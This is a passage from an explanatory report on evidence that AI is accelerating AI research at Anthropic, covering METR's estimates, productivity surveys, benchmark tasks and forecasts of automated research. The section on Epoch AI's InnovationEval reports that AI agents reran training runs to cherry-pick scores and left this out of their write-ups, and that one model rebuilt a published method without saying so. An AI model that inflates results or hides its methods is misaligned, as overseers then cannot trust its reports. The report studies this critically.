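| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Changing those assumptions produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

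METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also inflate the result. Suppose Anthropic's models normally gain 12 points a year on the index, gained only 10 a year in that period, and now gain 19. Progress would be 1.9 times as fast as in the slow period but only about 1.6 times as fast as normal. But newer models have strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before it included Anthropic's most recent internal models.

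METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, and progress on them may not carry over fully to vaguer work. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models harder to tell apart.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder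 to check.

There are reasons to take METR's judgement seriously anyway. It kept control of its conclusions, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

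### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would have added about 0.8 times the earlier rate, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. If progress is actually only 1.4 times as fast, AI would have added about 0.32 times the earlier rate.

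*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One employee said that hiring was probably the most important. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try many more.

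Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the credit belonged to AI. A company could settle the question by taking AI away from a random half of its researchers for several months, but that experiment would be hard to run. METR's 80% is therefore a judgement based on interviews and internal data, and much of the supporting evidence remains secret.

AI's share of the research matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the difference. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the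 assessment, thinks it already has.

METR's figure compares current progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, so it does not settle this. The fastest sustained rate before AI helped much may have been higher than that average, and the ratio would be lower if measured against that rate. But AI was already helping somewhat during 2025, so the baseline may include part of its contribution, which would make the ratio too low.

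Anthropic's statements were hard to interpret before METR published its assessment. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR read the private version and calculated a speedup by a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall figure might exceed 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold.

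### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both more computing power for training and better algorithms, and AI researchers work mainly on the algorithms.

Suppose a company normally triples both the computing power it uses for training and the efficiency of its algorithms each year. Together, these have the same effect as nine times as much computing power. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which is equivalent to 81 times as much computing power. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. That normally takes three years, so work on algorithms must go three times as fast.

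Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiments).

If the supply of experiments follows its usual trend, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the first step and estimates that it requires four to nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that about ten times as much labour might now be needed.

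The next table applies the first two steps of this argument to METR's range of estimates. It assumes that computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall progress | Progress in algorithms | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as much |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
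| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

The range is very wide, and the result also depends heavily on how much labour contributes to research. Ho and Whitfill estimated labour's share at one third instead of one half. With that share, an overall figure of 1.9 would require about 22 times as much labour. Cotra's estimate of ten therefore shows that a seemingly modest acceleration can imply a very large change in researchers' productivity, but it doesn't establish how large the change has been.

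In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Cotra is surprised by how closely this matches the estimate of ten. But the calculation behind that estimate could have produced a wide range of answers. The polls consisted of emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

### Why self-reported productivity is weak evidence

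Anthropic ran a more careful poll in March 2026, asking 130 research employees how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found large gains plausible but thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

People can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer; METR, 2026).

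That trial is out of date, since the models of early 2025 were far less capable than current ones. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, and a follow-up trial showed some evidence of a speed-up. But METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, so it considered the new data very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was. The earlier trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

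Measuring how long a task takes has also become harder. If a developer runs four agents for an hour and each finishes one task, the time per task can be counted as an hour or as 15 minutes. This problem, which METR (2026) raises in a February progress report, will affect any trial that relies on people recording their hours.

Speed may also be the wrong thing to measure. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) distinguished between how much faster people finish tasks and how much more value they produce. Suppose an engineer normally completes two tasks a day, each worth 10 points to the company. With AI, the engineer also completes eight small tasks worth one point each. The engineer now finishes five times as many tasks, but their total value rises by only 40%, from 20 points to 28.

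Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but the company would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's work.

METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the survey's results provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and past difficulty in getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

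### What the amount of code shows

Records of finished code, which do not depend on anyone's memory, show that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold growth almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. AI can write three lines where a person would have written one, and it can write code that nobody needs.

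Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that the figure implies a large effect on research. If each line is as useful as it was before 2025, all the economic models Kwa tried make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive from coding agents alone. A simple version shows why. Suppose research output is proportional to

√(code × other work).

If other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If the new code is twice as wordy, the useful amount grows only fourfold and output doubles. If four fifths of the extra code is useless, output rises by only about 55%. So the result depends on a judgement about the code's quality, which can't be made by counting lines. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

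The quality of AI-written code has improved. In a progress report, METR (2025) described running an agent on a few software tasks from its trial. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026.

Human review may now be limiting how much of the extra code is useful, since people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic has another Claude model check every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website.

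### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI does. It also included measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. A post on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), points out that these figures describe how a company makes its models, unlike ordinary benchmarks, which measure what the models can do.

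The index sorts work into levels by how much of it AI does and who makes the decisions. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) describes one level at which AI "collaborates" with people and a higher one at which it "leads", making more of the important decisions. A Claude model rated about 15,000 sampled tasks, and by its ratings Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

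The sample is too large for chance to explain the rise. Even if only a sixth of the tasks came from August, the margin of error for the 26% would be under two percentage points.

Errors by the rater are a more serious concern. If Claude wrongly labeled 10% of other work as AI-led and missed 10% of the work that was AI-led, a true share of 20% would show up as 26%. But with the same error rates, Claude would have reported at least 10% in February. The very low starting figure therefore shows that Claude did not simply overcredit AI, at least for work from that time. It could have begun to do so later, for example if newer models described their own contributions more confidently.

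The index has no level for projects AI does without any human direction, so a rising share of AI-led work doesn't show how close Anthropic is to removing people from the process. GovAI describes the 26% as work done with high-level supervision, so a person could still have chosen the goal and decided whether to believe the result. METR's interviews support this reading. The team found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

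The index also covers only part of AI's contribution. By Amdahl's law, automating 26% of the work would make research far less than twice as fast. If AI has come close to doubling the rate of progress, much of its effect must come from helping people with work they still lead.

Anthropic published its methods partly so that other companies could report comparable figures. In September, OpenAI described its own use of AI in research, and it says it is building an automated AI researcher. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, cite that description alongside evidence that AI can write research software, create datasets and improve a program's score on a fixed measure. They point out that doing many of the separate jobs in research doesn't show that AI can carry a whole project from an idea to a sound result.

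### Where AI is already far ahead

AI does best when people have fixed the goal and a computer can measure progress towards it. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, aiming for the fastest version that still passes the original correctness checks.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. The speed-up doubled roughly every 12 weeks over those 11 months. A skilled researcher would need between four and eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

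This does not mean that Claude can make Anthropic's own training runs 52 times faster. A speed-up that large is possible only if the starting program wastes most of the available computing power, and companies have already worked hard to make their largest training runs efficient.

Models have improved almost as quickly at reproducing research. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper, and the model has to rerun the code and confirm the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The test requires care and persistence, but the original researchers have already had the idea and made it work.

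### A complete project with a fixed score

Claude agents had a harder job when they studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, because nobody told them which methods to try. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, while the agents closed 97%. If the floor were a score of 60 and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

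The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. The result shows that a company can buy this sort of research cheaply and run a lot of it at once. AI may not have been better hour for hour, though, because two people working for a week might put in 80 to 100 hours between them, and they could have closed more of the gap with as much time as the agents had.

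People had also chosen the question and decided how to score the results, and they still had to test whether the winning result held outside the experiment. It did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the score was an imperfect guide. The agents may have found methods too specific to the small models in the experiment.

### Inventing a method that people had already found

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether an agent could make a real discovery in machine learning. The researchers chose a recent human-written paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked models that had never seen the paper to invent a method to beat a strong existing one, and compared the improvement with SDPO's.

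GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the training and interpret the results.

Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, so comparing methods after the same number of training steps can overstate its benefit, because a faster method could have run more steps in the same time. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that broke the terms of the task, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

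Both agents described their results as better than they were. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best scores. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

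If people have to check every result because an agent may have inflated it, the agent saves them less time. In a loop without people, a later system would build on the inflated result as though it were real.

Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the original improvement, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble both coming up with the idea and making it work. CORE-Bench, by contrast, provides the original code with the paper.

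The comparison is a demanding one because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked well enough for its inventors to publish it, and most research ideas don't work that well. A typical human team given 3,000 hours of computing time on the same problem might also have fallen well short of SDPO. Anthropic's test had the opposite bias, because it used 129 moments at which its researchers had chosen badly. InnovationEval has covered only one discovery so far, so its 15% is a poor estimate of how AI would do on others.

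Still, the difference from the 97% in Anthropic's project is large, and the age of the models cannot explain it, because Sol and Fable 5 are newer than the Claude agents that studied supervision.

### Set goals and open ones

Having a score does not by itself explain when AI succeeds. The agents in InnovationEval had one, since they could train a model with their method and measure how well it performed. They struggled because each trial used up some of the computing budget, and chance could easily hide a small improvement or make one appear where there was none. When Claude speeds up a program, by contrast, it can quickly see whether the new version is faster.

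The two tasks also needed different kinds of ideas. A program can become much faster through a series of known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise found that models could match experts on machine-learning tasks without using any component new to the literature. InnovationEval required a new method, but both agents used existing ones.

In its update of 20 November, METR tested work that has no automatic score. It had long measured progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete about half the time. According to figures Anthropic cites, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The last increase was three doublings, or one every four months. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was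 at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks were too short to measure it properly.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

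In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI that METR could use, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are harder to interpret than a time in seconds, because they depend on what METR's staff find useful and on whose opinion of an argument counts as right. But designing good tests is a normal part of AI research, and a self-improving system would need to do it whenever its old tests stopped being informative.

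| Task | What people provided | How the AI could check its progress | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a training program | The program and the correctness checks | Run the code and time it | About 52 times as fast, compared with 4 times for a person in four to eight hours |
| Supervising a stronger model | The question and the scoring rule | Calculate the score | 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two researchers |
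| Inventing a training method | The aim and an existing method to beat | Costly training runs with noisy results | 15% of the human method's improvement |
| Designing a test of AI | A general request | No automatic check | No design that METR's staff considered useful |

The order of the rows fits the idea that AI does worse as checking becomes slower and the goal less definite. Four tasks are too few to separate those two causes, especially as the tests used different models. A good experiment would keep the task the same and vary one thing, such as how much each trial costs or whether the agent knows how its work will be scored. Jaffe and Sherburn began to do this by hiding the scoring rule on some of their tasks.

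The contrast may also explain how Anthropic can report such large gains while people still direct its research. If a researcher chooses a promising question and a sensible measure of success, agents can do much of the remaining work in a fraction of the time. Part of the researcher's job then becomes turning open problems into well-defined ones and checking that the agents have solved the problem, not just raised the score.

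## Forecasts of when AI research could run without people

Several forecasters moved up their dates for automated AI research in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Published forecasts now range from early 2027 to 2050, but much of that range comes from people forecasting different things.

### What each forecast is about

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, defines its automated coder milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company has a superhuman AI researcher, by the group's definition, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also forecasts top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at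 virtually all tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's newest dates, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

A company with a superhuman AI researcher could run its research without people, but might still do better with them. Suppose the best human team would make 100 units of progress a year without AI, AI alone would make 110, and the two together would make 150. The company has reached the milestone, but removing the people would slow its progress by more than a quarter.

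Patel gives one date for AI that matches the best AI researchers and a later date for AI that matches the best experts in every field. Between those dates, Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for "superhuman AI", a looser term, from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

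The most distant date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify, an AI system must be on sale, cost no more than a set amount to run, and outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

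| Forecaster | When, in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | 13 November | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | 13 November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
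| Sentinel | November | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | Fully automated AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Expert panel | April and May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

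Some of these forecasts are compatible despite their different dates. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 that the panel would not call AGI because it was too expensive to sell and poor at accounting. Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is also consistent with a median of 2040, because the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%.

The different milestones don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would easily meet the panel's standard of performance, and would probably become cheap enough in less than two decades. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of such AI before 2028 therefore conflicts with the panel's median of 2050. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the panel answered months before METR published its estimate. The panel's experts also disagreed a lot with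 one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### From METR's estimate to 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then use several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

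| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in researchers' speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
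| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods share much of their data, most of it from one company. The earliest date also relies on unusual runs of the model. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Keeping only the runs that match a surprising result works if the model is sound and its settings were off, but if the model left something out, those runs may match the result for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

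In the median retained run, AI already had the research taste of a typical researcher in September 2026. This is debatable, because METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as an explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. If Anthropic had doubled its computing power for experiments relative to the usual trend, that alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast, by one model's estimate. Anthropic had good reason to do so, because more productive researchers can make better use of experiments.

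Tadepalli also doubts reports of very large gains in researchers' speed. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Tadepalli calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. The figure fits a rule in which making researchers seven times as fast helps as much as having 49 times as many, since people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team to keep the newest models. By the same rule, this implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

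But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, so the answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli accepts that the true gain was probably larger, though not by much.

### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil part

Kokotajlo, a co-author of the November update, thinks that AI research would probably speed up a great deal once it was fully automated, and that current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn, would then disappear fairly quickly. In the discussion that Patel hosted, Erdil traced his disagreement with Kokotajlo to this predicted speedup, which forecasters call a software-only singularity.

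In this scenario, the feedback loop produces many tenfold improvements before it fades, without more chips or much new real-world data. It might bring ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's own earlier estimates of the returns parameter, made with colleagues, included values above and below 1.

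This one assumption could account for most of the gap between them. If they agreed on a 70% chance of automating AI research in time, Erdil's 20% forecast would imply about a 29% chance that expert-level ability in everything else would quickly follow, while a 55% forecast would imply about 79%.

Tadepalli points out that METR's estimate doesn't cover this step, only how quickly AI is taking over AI research. People who expect a longer wait often accept that AI research could be automated soon. They expect the delay to come afterwards, for instance because AI will need data from fields where nobody has collected much. An automated laboratory in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against Erdil's median forecast of 2040.

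### How much the choice of curve matters

Forecasts based on the automation index can easily give different dates from the same data. Claude led just under 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, a rise of about 25 percentage points in six months. If the share kept rising at that rate, it would reach 90% in late November 2027.

A share cannot exceed 100%, so many forecasters would use a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. On such a curve, the odds (the share that AI leads divided by the share it doesn't) grow by a constant factor each month. They rose from 1/99 to 26/74, or about 35-fold. Reaching 90% requires odds of 9, another 26-fold increase, which would take about five and a half months at that rate.

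| Curve through both points | Share in November 2026 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 39% | Late November 2027 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 67% | About February 2027 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 50% | 44% | Never |
| Exponential | Over 100%, which is impossible | Late October 2026 |

All four curves fit both points exactly, because each curve has two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a rate of growth. The two points therefore can't determine which curve is right. A third measurement could distinguish the straight line from the logistic curve that approaches 100%. It would be less useful for distinguishing the straight line from the curve that stops at 50%, because their predictions for November differ by only five or six percentage points, and errors in rating the tasks could easily hide a difference that small.

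The date from the logistic curve is also very sensitive to the first figure. If the February share was really 0.1%, the curve would reach 90% in late November 2026, more than two months earlier. The straight-line date would move by only about two weeks.

Anthropic's full graph shows more than these two points, but forecasters still have to choose how to extend it. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with the research plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

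With more data, researchers can fit each curve to part of the data and test how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* did this for four measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three of them. Two separate straight lines predicted those three best, which suggests that progress sped up once, possibly because of the introduction of reasoning models, rather than continuing to accelerate.

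No curve can turn "led" into "without people", because people still supervise the work that the index counts as led by AI.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Most forecasters have underestimated AI, especially in mathematics. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040.

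Forecasts of more routine progress were also too low. Most of the forecasters Todd compared expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier study which found that forecasts were also too low on three older benchmarks. However, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

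The people who expected the fastest progress have a more mixed record. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

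In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of research was then only 17% of what they had predicted.

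METR's November estimate reversed that result. If it is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. But Kokotajlo and co-author Thomas Larsen have overestimated AI research skills before. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they ranked 41st and 16th out of 413 people in a forecasting survey for 2025. Both did worst on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where progress was slower than they expected.

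Their dates have moved both earlier and later as a result. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only slight changes, and Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027.

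Others had expected much less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, predicted that progress would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's own investigators had not expected a substantial acceleration either. These errors are a reason to take the faster forecasts more seriously, but they concern how quickly AI improves at measurable work. They are weak evidence about whether automated research would then speed up further, which no one has yet been able to observe.

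### What would change the forecasters' minds

In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked forecasters how certain developments would change their estimates. The experts said they would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters would still be much more sceptical.

For the November forecasts, the arguments themselves show which observations matter:

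- *How fast AI's contribution has grown.* When Lifland and colleagues also required their model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, its dates became later. Better records of past months could therefore move the forecast without any new progress.
- *How much computing power Anthropic uses for experiments.* If it has only kept to its earlier trend, Tadepalli's alternative explanation for the acceleration fails.
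- *What Anthropic's researchers would give up to keep AI.* Tadepalli expects them to reject the idea of losing 98% of their colleagues. If they accepted it, the reports of very large gains would be much more credible.
- *Whether gains in AI research spread to other fields.* Quick improvement where data are scarce would support Kokotajlo's view, and slow improvement after research had been automated would support Erdil's.

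For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and robots that can do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo puts the odds of automated AI research by the end of 2027 at slightly better than even, so if it hasn't happened by then, that will be only modest evidence against his view.
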